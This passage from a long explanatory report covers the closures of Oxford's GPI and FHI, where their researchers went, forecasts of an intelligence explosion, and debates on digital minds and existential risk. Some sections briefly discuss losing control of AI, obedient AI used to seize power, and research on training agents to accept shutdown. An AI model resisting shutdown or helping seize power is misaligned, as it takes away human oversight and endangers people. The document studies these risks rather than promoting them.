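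Vivalt agreed that money had become harder to get and that this called for some different decisions. But she said that the reader's account was misleading, because GPI had other funders and a grant could pay for work many years ahead, so a gap in one funder's list didn't mean that GPI was running out of money. The reader apologised. Vivalt didn't address the point about postdocs. Her answer suggests that GPI had to be more careful with money in late 2024, not that it was about to run out, although a funder could have turned it down in the following months.

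In the same reply, Vivalt mentioned that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales would be acting director in the interim. "In the interim" suggests that GPI still expected to find a permanent director. That may have been difficult, because a new director would have had to raise money and manage staff in three disciplines, and a senior academic with a secure post elsewhere would have had to leave it or, like Vivalt, take leave. Funders are also less likely to make a large, long-term grant when they don't know who will be in charge. The lack of a permanent director could therefore have turned a manageable shortage of money into a serious one, though nobody from GPI has said publicly that it did.

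GPI may also have needed a base in Oxford less than before. It prioritized work that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce, and less of the work met that description as more academics took up its questions. Vivalt wanted most of GPI's influence to come through researchers at other universities, and described its own economics and psychology teams as "stubs". She argued that established academics are spread across many universities and can't easily move, so an institute that relies on its own postdocs misses most of the people who could contribute. Even the postdocs eventually take jobs elsewhere. Most of the research now took place outside GPI, which she considered a sign that the field had matured.

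If she was right, closing GPI would do less damage than closing an institute whose work nobody else was doing. But she was defending a strategy for an institute she expected to continue. A network like this still needs someone to organise workshops, host visitors and read drafts, and GPI had been paying people to do that.

### How the two closures compare

GPI and FHI had the same host. *Andreas Mogensen*, a University of Oxford staff profile, places GPI in the Faculty of Philosophy. The two cases differ in several ways, so the shared host is not enough to conclude that the faculty closed both.

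| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Years open | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy | Faculty of Philosophy |
| Early funding | Mostly the Oxford Martin School | Open Philanthropy and two private donors |
| Later funding | Mostly Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy and others |
| Hiring in 2023 and 2024 | Frozen since 2020 | A few new staff in AI and psychology |
| Academic style | Informal, across many disciplines | Mostly papers for philosophy and economics journals |
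| Public controversy | Bostrom's 1996 email | Nothing comparable on record |
| Reason for closing | Obstruction by the faculty, according to FHI | None published |

The most informative difference between GPI and FHI is in hiring. Three of the postdocs who joined GPI in 2021 and early 2022 were recruited in autumn 2020, about when FHI's hiring freeze began, so GPI might have got their contracts approved in time. That can't explain the people Vivalt hired for AI and psychology, because she didn't arrive until 2023, when FHI had been unable to hire freely for more than two years. The faculty was therefore still willing to employ people to study the dangers of AI, as long as they worked at GPI.

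FHI's hiring was still frozen when GPI was recruiting. A general pause in hiring at the start of the pandemic, which some people have suggested as the reason for FHI's freeze, can't explain this, though it might explain a few months of 2020.

FHI and GPI had similar funders, so Open Philanthropy's money can't have been what made FHI unacceptable to the faculty. FHI had a large grant that it couldn't spend. GPI could hire, but its dependence on Open Philanthropy was a risk because it had to keep raising money to pay people, which gave its funders more control over its future than FHI's had.

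GPI had no scandal like the one over Bostrom's email, and there is no evidence that Bankman-Fried's fraud had anything to do with the closure. GPI was closely linked to effective altruism, whose reputation suffered after his arrest, and MacAskill was one of its founders. A university worried about that connection had a reason to keep its distance from GPI too. But GPI stayed open for more than two and a half years after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, and hired people during that time.

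Unlike FHI's staff, GPI's haven't openly blamed the faculty. That is some evidence that the faculty didn't force GPI out, but it isn't very strong. FHI's leaders were angry, and several were leaving the usual academic career path, which made it easier to complain. Philosophers who want another university job have good reason to be discreet, and some of GPI's people still had ties to Oxford, including Greaves, who is a professor of philosophy there.

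### Did academic respectability protect GPI?

By the standards of a philosophy faculty, GPI's publication record was excellent for an institute that lasted only seven years. Its philosophers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the field's most selective journals. GPI's list also includes papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two of the most prestigious economics journals, although affiliates employed at other universities wrote those papers.

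Respectability probably helped GPI. It gave the faculty a reason to value GPI's work even if they didn't agree with longtermism, and it is one of the clearest differences between GPI and FHI during the years of the freeze. Other differences could have mattered as much. GPI was smaller than FHI had been at its peak, so it would have made fewer demands on the faculty's administrators, and Greaves was already an established member of the faculty when she became director. Without the faculty's own account, outsiders can't tell how much of GPI's easier treatment was due to its publications.

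Any protection GPI had was limited to its relations with the faculty. Publishing in *Ethics* didn't fund salaries, and GPI's grants couldn't pay for permanent contracts at Oxford. If a funder withdrew or nobody suitable wanted to be director, the faculty could have no posts to offer GPI's philosophers, even if it thought highly of them.

A good publication record may make it easier for an institute to close quietly. A postdoc with several papers in good journals can apply for jobs in any philosophy department, an option many of FHI's researchers didn't have. GPI's staff could therefore leave one at a time for better jobs, without a public fight over the institute's survival. This is a guess, but it would fit with how little anyone has said about the closure.

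### What happened to the programmes

GPI's working paper series continued into the institute's last year, and Thornley's proof about agents that accept shutdown was number 5 for 2025. GPI's website still has the full list of publications, summaries of selected papers and the three research agendas. People can sign up there for news of any future project that continues GPI's mission. Several papers were still awaiting publication when GPI compiled the list, so its researchers' work will keep appearing in journals for some time.

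The programmes that brought people together fared worse. GPI had organised workshops, a summer fellowship and two series of memorial lectures, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. It skipped the fellowship in 2024 and closed the following summer. Vivalt said GPI skipped the fellowship mainly because running it took researchers an enormous amount of time at one point in the year. She also thought a less frequent and more selective programme would achieve most of the same good, since an economics doctorate often takes six years and a student who missed one summer could apply for a later one.

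The predoctoral programme in economics also ended with the institute, and nobody has announced a replacement. GPI lists 14 placements for the programme's alumni, two of them at the London School of Economics. There is no public account of what happened to the doctoral students who were working with GPI's staff when it closed. The university awards their degrees, so the closure wouldn't have ended anyone's doctorate, though some students may have lost a supervisor or a desk.

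Some of GPI's philosophical work continues at LSE in London, which has set up a Global Priorities Research Group, led by Mogensen, to study how individuals and institutions should allocate their resources. The advertisement for its first two postdocs, *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, describes a mission very close to GPI's, including the emphasis on impartial concern for wellbeing. Applicants' research on the large-scale risks and opportunities of AI is desirable but not essential. According to the PhilEvents listing *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, the group will hold its first workshop on 16 and 17 December 2026. Greaves and Tarsney are among the speakers, and the topics include AI and how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds.

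The LSE group is much smaller than GPI was, and its mission is limited to philosophical research, so it doesn't replace GPI's work in economics or psychology. Its postdocs each have funding for four years, and LSE would like them to start in September 2027, more than two years after GPI closed.

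## Where did the researchers go?

Most of the people who led the two institutes still write about AI or the long-term future, but they now work at different institutions. Greaves stayed at Oxford as a professor of philosophy. Mogensen moved to LSE, and PhilEvents lists Tarsney at the University of Toronto Scarborough. MacAskill is a senior research fellow at Forethought, an independent organisation that studies how to prepare for very rapid progress in AI.

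In the table, a dash means that the person's present employer is unconfirmed as of December 2026.

| Researcher | Former post | Present post | Recent subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director, FHI | — (has left Oxford) | Life in a world with very advanced AI |
| Toby Ord | Senior research fellow, FHI | — | How AI has changed since he estimated its risks |
| Anders Sandberg | Senior researcher, FHI | — | The AI race and Swedish policy |
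| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Head of FHI's programme for young researchers | — (published with Forethought in 2025) | AI tools that could reduce existential risk |
| William MacAskill | Research fellow, GPI | Senior research fellow, Forethought | Preparing for rapid AI progress, and how donors can help |
| Hilary Greaves | Director, GPI | Professor of philosophy, Oxford | How many decisions longtermism applies to |
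| Andreas Mogensen | Assistant director for philosophy, GPI | Associate professorial research fellow, LSE | How to set priorities among the world's problems |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher, GPI | University of Toronto Scarborough | How many decisions longtermism applies to |
| Adam Bales | Acting director, GPI | — | Whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility |
| Elliott Thornley | Philosopher, GPI | — | Training AI agents to accept shutdown |
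| Bradford Saad | Philosopher, GPI | — | Digital minds |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher, GPI | — | Objections to arguments for AI risk |

Not all of the researchers left because an institute closed. Cotton-Barratt and the governance team left FHI in 2021. MacAskill was publishing with Forethought in March 2025, four months before GPI closed.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think people should start preparing now for the problems this would cause, of which losing control of AI is only one.

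To show what such a decade might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

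People would still think, argue and hold elections at the usual speed during an intelligence explosion, whereas if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen in less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore offers a second comparison, in which the century lasts as long as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this because of how quickly the supply of AI research labour is growing. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the amount people can do. Several trends contribute to this. Developers have used about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train leading models. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Improvements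 that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, are worth roughly another factor of three, though this last figure is an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Multiplying them gives

4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40

so the best models improve as if the computing power behind them had grown more than thirtyfold every year.

As long as AI does only a small part of the world's research, this growth barely affects the total. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort and AI supplies 1. Suppose also that human effort grows by 5% a year and AI effort grows tenfold, which is slower than the trend above.

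| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 105 | 10 | 115 | 14% |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 210 | 83% |
| 3 | 116 | 1,000 | 1,116 | 431% |

In the first year, an observer might conclude that AI helps science modestly. Two years later, machines supply almost all research effort. The numbers are made up, but they show why MacAskill and Moorhouse don't treat slow growth in research so far as evidence that growth will stay slow.

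### The problems besides AI takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that almost everything depends on whether developers can make it do what they intend. People who hold this view think humanity will lose control for good if developers fail, but can otherwise ask the superintelligence to solve its other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a range of what they call "grand challenges", developments that would force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power, for example, or someone might build new biological weapons or swarms of armed drones. Governments would also have to decide who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds should have.

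Superintelligent advisers might help with much of this, but some decisions would have to be made before they exist, and others get harder with time. Rival countries might agree today to share the power that comes with advanced AI because none of them knows who will be ahead, but a country with a clear lead would have much less reason to sign. Slow institutions also need to start early. A treaty on property in space that takes eight years to negotiate would be finished only near the end of the accelerated decade unless diplomats had begun before it.

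MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that democratic countries start now on spreading data centres and the chip supply chain among themselves, so that no one can easily monopolise advanced AI. They also want developers to start building AI that helps groups of people reason and negotiate. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) develop this last idea and argue that people who work on existential risk should put more effort into speeding up the most useful applications. But a tool that helps diplomats reason could also help AI companies build stronger models. The proposal works best for tools that commercial competition would deliver late.

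### Could the acceleration stall?

The table above treats AI effort and human effort as interchangeable, which is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Research requires experiments as well as thought. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two years of design and eight of clinical trials. If AI does the design in an afternoon, the drug still takes eight years. Companies could produce more drugs each year by testing many more at once, but they would need more patients, nurses and hospitals. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive in fields like drug development and particle physics, and faster in mathematics and computer science. A century's progress in a decade might therefore be very uneven, with a hundred years of new software and perhaps twenty of new medicine.

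AI research is an important special case because it takes place mostly on computers and because better AI can speed up everything else. Researchers at Forethought call one version of this a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms quickly without needing new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether the returns to software research, r, are greater or less than one, where r is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles.

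If AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. When r is above 1, each doubling of the software takes less time than the one before, about 70% as long if r is 2. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. If r is a half, each takes twice as long as the last, so even rapid early progress soon becomes very slow. Estimating r gives researchers a way to try to measure what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, or how hard a system is to improve.

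Even if r is high, the researchers might run out of computing power for experiments, or have to wait for each new model to finish training. Tillman and Davidson discuss a subtler version of the first problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Some of the most valuable algorithms, including the transformer behind today's language models, only show their benefits at large scale. A million automated researchers who could each run only small experiments might try such an idea, see no benefit and discard it. Tillman and Davidson also consider whether AI might run short of data, or perform well in the laboratory but poorly in the real world. Davidson thinks neither would stop the intelligence explosion. AI companies hold most of the measurements that would settle these questions, and Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for publishing them.

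There is some recent evidence on how much AI research AI can already do. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the organisation that FHI's governance team became, cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision. Five months earlier the figure was 1%. A share of the work is different from a gain in speed, though. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would go only about 35% faster, because

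1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

At 90% it would go ten times faster. So the present figure fits fairly ordinary progress, but the rise from 1% to 26% is a good reason to take MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario seriously. Their case for preparing is also more robust than their forecast, because a tenfold speed-up in a few fields, or a threefold one everywhere, would still leave governments very little time.

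### Making the future better

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, with their claim that a surviving civilisation could easily achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, supply the moral reason for caring about so many challenges at once. That fraction may seem too pessimistic for a society that is rich, peaceful and free. But a rich and peaceful society could still mistreat its digital minds, and if they made up most of the population, most lives in it would go badly. Suppose the value of the future depends on five things of this sort and society gets each of them 60% right. If the shares multiply, so that a failure in one spoils the others, the result is

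0.6^5 ≈ 0.08

or 8% of the best possible outcome. If they add up independently, the result is 60%. On the first assumption, improving the future could be worth far more than preventing a small risk of extinction. On the second, survival already secures most of what matters, and even a perfect future would be less than twice as good. Much of the disagreement about MacAskill's priorities comes down to which assumption is closer to the truth, and it is difficult to see what evidence could decide it.

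People also disagree about what a better future would be. Extinction is bad according to nearly every moral view, so a utilitarian and a Catholic can both support tracking asteroids, but they may want opposite things from a civilisation that can create new kinds of minds. A donor who tries to move the future from one tenth of its potential to two tenths may be making it worse by someone else's standards. This objection applies fully to efforts to promote particular values, but only partly to efforts to keep power widely distributed, since those leave later generations free to argue about values.

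MacAskill has since turned to what donors should do. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and Mia Taylor discuss spending charitable money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion. If a donation could hire thousands of automated researchers for a few crucial months, it might be better to save for those months than to spend everything now. They also discuss why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving to other people.

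In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists, whose movement MacAskill helped found, have grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. The first complaint is a reason to check who funds a piece of research and what they stand to gain, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals to prevent a monopoly on AI would also constrain the companies if governments adopted them. The second complaint is harder to answer, because anyone who gives equal weight to digital minds has to consider futures in which humans are a small minority.

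### Bostrom since FHI

Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* in 2024, the year FHI closed. *Superintelligence* was about how advanced AI could go wrong, whereas *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do with their lives if it went right and fixed everything. He probably wrote most of the book before he left Oxford, so his departure probably had little to do with the change of mood.

Nick Bostrom's view of the timing has also changed. According to Noor Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025), he told a London newspaper that "It's all happening now" and that he was impressed by how fast AI had developed. When he wrote about it in the early 2010s, the subject was much more speculative.

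*Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported Bostrom's estimate that advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. This theoretical estimate describes people who stop ageing but still have accidents. A healthy young adult in a rich country has about a one in 1,400 chance of dying each year, and people whose risk stayed at that level would live for 1,400 years on average.

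Numbers like these give people alive today a strong personal reason to want superintelligence soon. Someone who expects to live another forty years and cares only about their expected lifespan should accept up to a 97% chance that the attempt kills them if success would give them 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Few people would take that bet. Those who refuse might reasonably value their next forty years more than forty years in the distant future, or object to someone else making the bet for them.

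The comparison is also misleading, because the choice is usually between building superintelligence now and building it later. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% now and would fall to 10% after five years of safety research. Launching now gives everyone an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. For someone with a 1% chance of dying each year, waiting gives about 1,200 years, so they should wait. For an older person with a 5% chance, waiting gives only about 980. People of different ages would therefore have different interests in how fast AI companies move, even if they all agreed about the risks.

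All of this counts only people who are already alive. The best objection to counting only them is Bostrom's own 2013 argument about the astronomical number of people who might live later. By that argument, a five-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would be far better than no delay, even after counting the many people who would die while waiting. Someone who rejects the astronomical numbers, as Thorstad does, will give more weight to the interests of the living. The case for speed then depends mostly on how much a delay would reduce the risk.

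### Digital minds

MacAskill and Moorhouse list the rights of digital beings among the issues governments should settle early. Former GPI researchers and their collaborators have tried to find out how soon that might be necessary. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and people who study digital minds. Only systems capable of subjective experience counted as digital minds, so a system that merely behaved as if it were in pain wouldn't qualify.

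The median expert thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The experts also forecast when someone would create one.

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Most of the probability falls before 2050, and the second half of the century adds only 15 percentage points. This would make sense if the experts' main doubt was whether computers can have experiences at all, since a few more decades of engineering wouldn't change that. They also expected digital minds to widely claim that they were conscious and had rights, and society to disagree about whether to believe them. They were divided on whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall.

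Caviola and Saad warn that their sample may overrepresent people who think digital minds are especially likely or important. Adding 67 experts more sceptical than any participant would have lowered the median to around the lowest answer in the original sample. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes a related gap, that nobody had published a survey of AI technical experts in general, and surveys AI researchers and the public.

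A bigger sample would make the survey a better guide to opinion, but we might not learn much more about consciousness from it. An engineer can know exactly how a language model works and still have no better idea than anyone else whether it feels anything. These forecasts are more useful as evidence of disagreement. If informed people give a one-in-five chance that digital minds will exist by 2030, and nobody knows how to test for them, governments could soon face demands that they have no agreed way to judge. They can prepare for that without believing the median is right.

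Hendrycks (2026) has a more fundamental worry. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. To illustrate the reasoning he fears, suppose human survival is worth 1 and a vast civilisation of happy digital minds is worth 1,000. A cautious policy gives a 95% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second. A reckless policy lowers the chance of human survival to 70% but raises the chance of the digital civilisation to 20%. Someone who simply adds up expected welfare gets about 101 for the cautious policy and 201 for the reckless one.

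Caviola and Saad don't recommend anything like this, and their results give a reason to resist it. The calculation assumes that the digital minds would be happy, which the experts couldn't agree on. If the digital minds' lives were bad on balance, the same calculation would overwhelmingly favour caution. Someone could also accept that digital minds matter while denying that anyone may risk eight billion human lives to create them. But longtermists can't dismiss the objection as a caricature, because some of their largest estimates of the future's value are so large because they include digital minds. Anyone who relies on those estimates needs to explain why they support protecting humanity rather than replacing it.

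### What changed with the move

Researchers began turning to AI before the institutes closed. GPI had already shifted much of its philosophy and psychology work to AI, and Caviola and Saad ran their survey while it was still open. The clearer change is in the range of practical topics. MacAskill's work at GPI was largely about whether the far future should guide our decisions, and he now writes about chip supply chains and what donors should buy. In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race is defining our future"), an essay published in Swedish by the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, Sandberg urges Sweden's decision-makers to take the AI companies' warnings seriously and plan accordingly.

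Researchers outside the university can publish quickly. Forethought put *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on its website on 11 March 2025, *AI Tools for Existential Security* three days later, and Eth and Davidson's paper on 26 March. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by contrast, first circulated in 2019 and came out in a book from Oxford University Press in 2025. But they too made their paper available as soon as it was ready, as GPI's authors usually did, and it was formal publication that took the following years. The dates don't show how long any of this work took to write, so they don't establish that leaving Oxford made people faster.

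Forethought writes for a different audience. It often publishes a paper with a summary of the main points and a podcast episode of an hour or more, in which an author answers questions. A policy adviser is more likely to listen to the podcast than to read a philosophy journal. Fast publication also suits a subject that changes quickly. An article that relied on Anthropic's figure of 1% for automated research would have been badly out of date five months later, when many journals would still have been reviewing it.

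The costs and benefits of peer review are hard to measure from outside. A referee might have pressed MacAskill and Moorhouse on whether AI labour can replace laboratory work, or asked them to cut the speculative parts that make the paper interesting. Authors can also get criticism in other ways. Thornley and his colleagues, for example, found a flaw in some of their shutdown experiments and posted corrected results about six months after the earlier version.

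Researchers who stayed in universities still have to meet academic standards. LSE wants the two postdocs in Mogensen's group to have the potential to publish in top journals or with leading academic presses. They will spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set. Their salaries start at £43,277, and the posts are fixed-term, as FHI's were. For a young philosopher who wants a permanent academic job, four years of funding and a few papers in good journals may matter more than being able to work faster at Forethought.

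## What does the Institute for Ethics in AI say about catastrophic risk?

The Institute for Ethics in AI does not appear to have taken a position on whether AI could cause human extinction, whether companies should pause AI development, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. Several people connected with the Institute have given their own opinions, and they disagree sharply.

*About the Institute* includes "safety and governance" in the mission of the Institute for Ethics in AI, but the examples it gives are face recognition, voter profiling, brain-machine interfaces, armed drones and the future of employment. The Institute hopes to do for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics 40 years ago. This aim differs from FHI's, because medical ethicists mostly help doctors and hospitals decide how to treat people, and few ask whether medicine might destroy humanity.

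The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* lists 27 posts between December 2023 and March 2026. Three are about work, two are about autonomous weapons, and none mentions extinction or superintelligence in its title. A post from October 2026, *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, discusses a new United Nations resolution. Titles are an imperfect guide, since a post about safe AI development could easily cover extreme risks, but FHI's researchers would have named those risks in their titles.

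### Money and leadership

Oxford announced a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman in June 2019, its largest since the Renaissance according to Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019). The money also paid for the Schwarzman Centre, a shared humanities building where the Institute is now based. Schwarzman told the Associated Press, in a story NDTV carried, that AI could be an enormous force for good but also had a downside. ITPro's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research* noted that he had recently given MIT $350 million for a computing and AI centre and had worked with President Trump. Alliance magazine reported that Louise Richardson, then the vice-chancellor, called the gift a significant endorsement of the humanities.

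John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, came from King's College London to be the Institute's first director (Pickles 2020, *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*). Oxford recruited the initial academic team in 2020, the year FHI's hiring freeze began. They were all philosophers, according to Birkbeck's *Oxford Launches Institute for Ethics in AI with Team of Philosophers*. The Institute has since grown to nine senior academics, six postdocs and nine people who run its finances, events and communications, according to its staff list, *Institute team*. In its last years, FHI had a part-time administrator on loan from the faculty.

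Tasioulas resigned in September 2025. *Questions about Sexual Harassment at Oxford* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that the university had begun investigating harassment allegations against him five months earlier. Bloomberg did not describe the allegations or report any findings. Tasioulas denies the allegations and says he will take legal action, according to Leiter Reports' *Sexual harassment at Oxford (a continuing saga, alas)* (2025).

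Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who works on ethics and the mind, succeeded him. The Institute's announcement, *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*, described a 12-month interim term, but he now appears on the staff list simply as director.

### Ethics as more than optimisation

Tasioulas developed an approach he calls humanistic ethics. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) contrasts it with the view, which he thinks is common among AI scientists, economists and officials, that the right action is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. His main example of this view is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns that AI more capable than people could escape human control.

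Tasioulas thinks this view has fatal flaws. Satisfying the most preferences could mean feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoy watching. Preferences can also be racist, rest on false information, or reflect what people have learned to put up with. A woman who has heard all her life that she can't be an engineer may not want to be one. Tasioulas thinks ethics should help people decide what to want, so it can't take their existing wants as the final measure of value.

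He argues instead that there are many values, including friendship, achievement, play, justice and mercy, and that no common scale measures them all. Some choices are clearly better than others, but there may be no single best one. One of his examples is bail. Researchers who want algorithms to make bail decisions more consistent often treat each decision as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend, which leaves out considerations such as the effect on the accused's children. Suppose a judge gives each of three options a score out of ten on two values.

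| Option | Protecting the public | Keeping a family together | Total, equal weights | Total, public safety counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 9 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Release with weekly reporting | 5 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Release with no conditions | 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Releasing the accused with no conditions is a mistake, because weekly reporting protects the public better and is just as good for the family. But the choice between detention and weekly reporting depends on how much weight to give the public's protection and the family's interests. An engineer who builds a system to optimise has to choose those weights, and Tasioulas thinks there may be no correct choice. If so, two judges who decide differently might both be reasonable, and an algorithm that removed the difference wouldn't necessarily be correcting an error.

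Tasioulas's view is close to Bales and Thornley's work on incomplete preferences at GPI. They describe how an agent chooses, while Tasioulas describes what is valuable, so neither theory implies the other. But both give engineers a reason not to assume that a good system must assign a number to everything.

Tasioulas also cares about how a decision is made. A cancer patient mostly wants an accurate diagnosis and has little reason to mind if a machine makes it, but a defendant facing prison has more at stake than accuracy. Even if a robot judge were less biased than a human one, it couldn't answer for its decision as a fellow citizen can, and it might not be able to give reasons the defendant could understand.

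Participation matters to him for similar reasons. He thinks a good life consists of doing worthwhile things successfully, which nobody can do passively, so a government could not give people good lives just by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He therefore doubts that a basic income would make up for mass unemployment unless people found something as fulfilling as work to do. He also thinks voting and arguing about politics affirm that citizens are free and equal, whether or not they improve policy.

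Tasioulas worries that large technology companies have shaped AI ethics to protect their own commercial ambitions. According to RUSI's *John Tasioulas*, his project on humanistic ethics with the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore had funding from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Such funding could affect what the researchers conclude, though Tasioulas's criticism of the industry suggests that it didn't make him more sympathetic to it.

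Tasioulas's objections are to Russell's ethics, and Russell's warning about losing control of AI doesn't depend on that ethics. If Tasioulas is right, keeping control may be even harder than Russell thought. A machine that only had to satisfy preferences could in principle learn them by watching what people choose. It would be much harder to specify or train a machine that had to respect many values with no common scale, some of which concern how people make decisions and not just the results.

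### Tools that help people think

Tasioulas tried to develop a more positive approach with Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient Greece at Stanford. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that AI doesn't require people to rethink ethics from the beginning, and that Aristotle offers the best framework available. More than 440 people, including the Greek prime minister, attended a conference on the subject in Athens in June 2024, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*.

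In *Greek Australian philosopher John Tasioulas on Artificial Intelligence and ethics*, an interview with Karagiannis, Tasioulas explained why he still considers himself an Aristotelian. He believes that ethics is centrally about human flourishing, and that people flourish largely by using their powers of reason. AI is the first technology that can perform many of the activities that used to require those powers. A machine that does all of someone's thinking may therefore take away part of what makes their life good, unlike a washing machine, which saves labour that few people miss.

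Ober and Tasioulas therefore favour "intelligent tools" that add to human ability without replacing people, according to the Institute for Humane Studies. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to find the weak points in an argument she has written would probably become a better lawyer. If she asks it to write the whole argument, she may save a day's work but learn nothing. Ober and Tasioulas intend their approach to guide industry codes and international law as well as personal habits, according to *The Lyceum Project* (2024) on the Blog of the APA.

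Philipp Koralus, the Institute's professor of philosophy and AI, applies philosophy to the design of such tools. He directs the Human-Centered AI Lab, which Ough took to be a replacement for FHI, and works on reason and agency. The lab builds open-source software to try to put ideas like these into practice. If a user asked whether to change jobs, a program designed to support independent reasoning might ask what they want from work and point out conflicts among their answers, without recommending a job.

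If developers built only tools like these, there would be less reason to fear the kind of machine Bostrom described. Drexler made a related proposal at FHI in 2019 for very capable systems without goals of their own. Both proposals face a similar objection. Customers will often pay for an agent that finishes a job unsupervised, and a company that refuses to sell one may lose them to a competitor. An ethics of tools would then need the support of laws or international agreements, much as a policy for preventing catastrophe would.

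### Véliz on predictions and power

Carissa Véliz, known for her book on personal data and political power, *Privacy Is Power*, argues that prediction is the main ethical problem with AI. She makes the argument in Véliz and Green (2026), *Prophecy*, an episode of the Institute's podcast in which she discusses her 2026 book of the same name. Machine learning systems use data about the past to fill in blanks, and people who act on the resulting predictions can make them come true.

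Her main example is hiring. Suppose that a company's software wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If five companies use unrelated software, the chance that all five wrongly reject the same good applicant is

0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000

If all five use the same software, it is still one in ten. The rejected applicant stays unemployed, and the software company can count this as a correct prediction. Véliz thinks such systems are especially hard on people with unusual careers, because the software looks for applicants who resemble people who did well before. She accepts predictions about whole populations, such as in public health, but thinks we shouldn't use predictions to decide what opportunities an individual gets.

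She thinks predictions by technology executives often work the same way. When the head of an AI company says that everyone will soon use AI for everything, people who believe it buy AI. She therefore describes many predictions as power plays in disguise and advises people to treat them as "invitations for defiance".

Véliz puts warnings of extinction in the same category. She says people invoke existential threat to justify almost anything, and that some philosophers have argued the danger could justify total surveillance. She points out that totalitarian states tend to murder some groups of people, so such a state is itself an existential risk to those groups. She also thinks that the warnings make AI look more powerful than it is, and that people already have the means to kill one another on a massive scale.

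The concern about surveillance is the strongest part of this argument, because a government could abuse surveillance even if the danger were real. But it isn't an argument against worrying about existential risk. A permanent totalitarian state would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived, because it would destroy most of humanity's potential. Someone who takes both dangers seriously has to compare them rather than assume that more surveillance makes people safer.

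A warning also differs from a sales pitch because it is usually meant to prevent the harm it predicts. An executive who predicts that everyone will buy AI wants that to happen, while someone who predicts a flood usually wants people to build a wall. But a warning about AI can also be a sales pitch, since an AI company may attract investors by describing its product as dangerously powerful. That is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from the answer.

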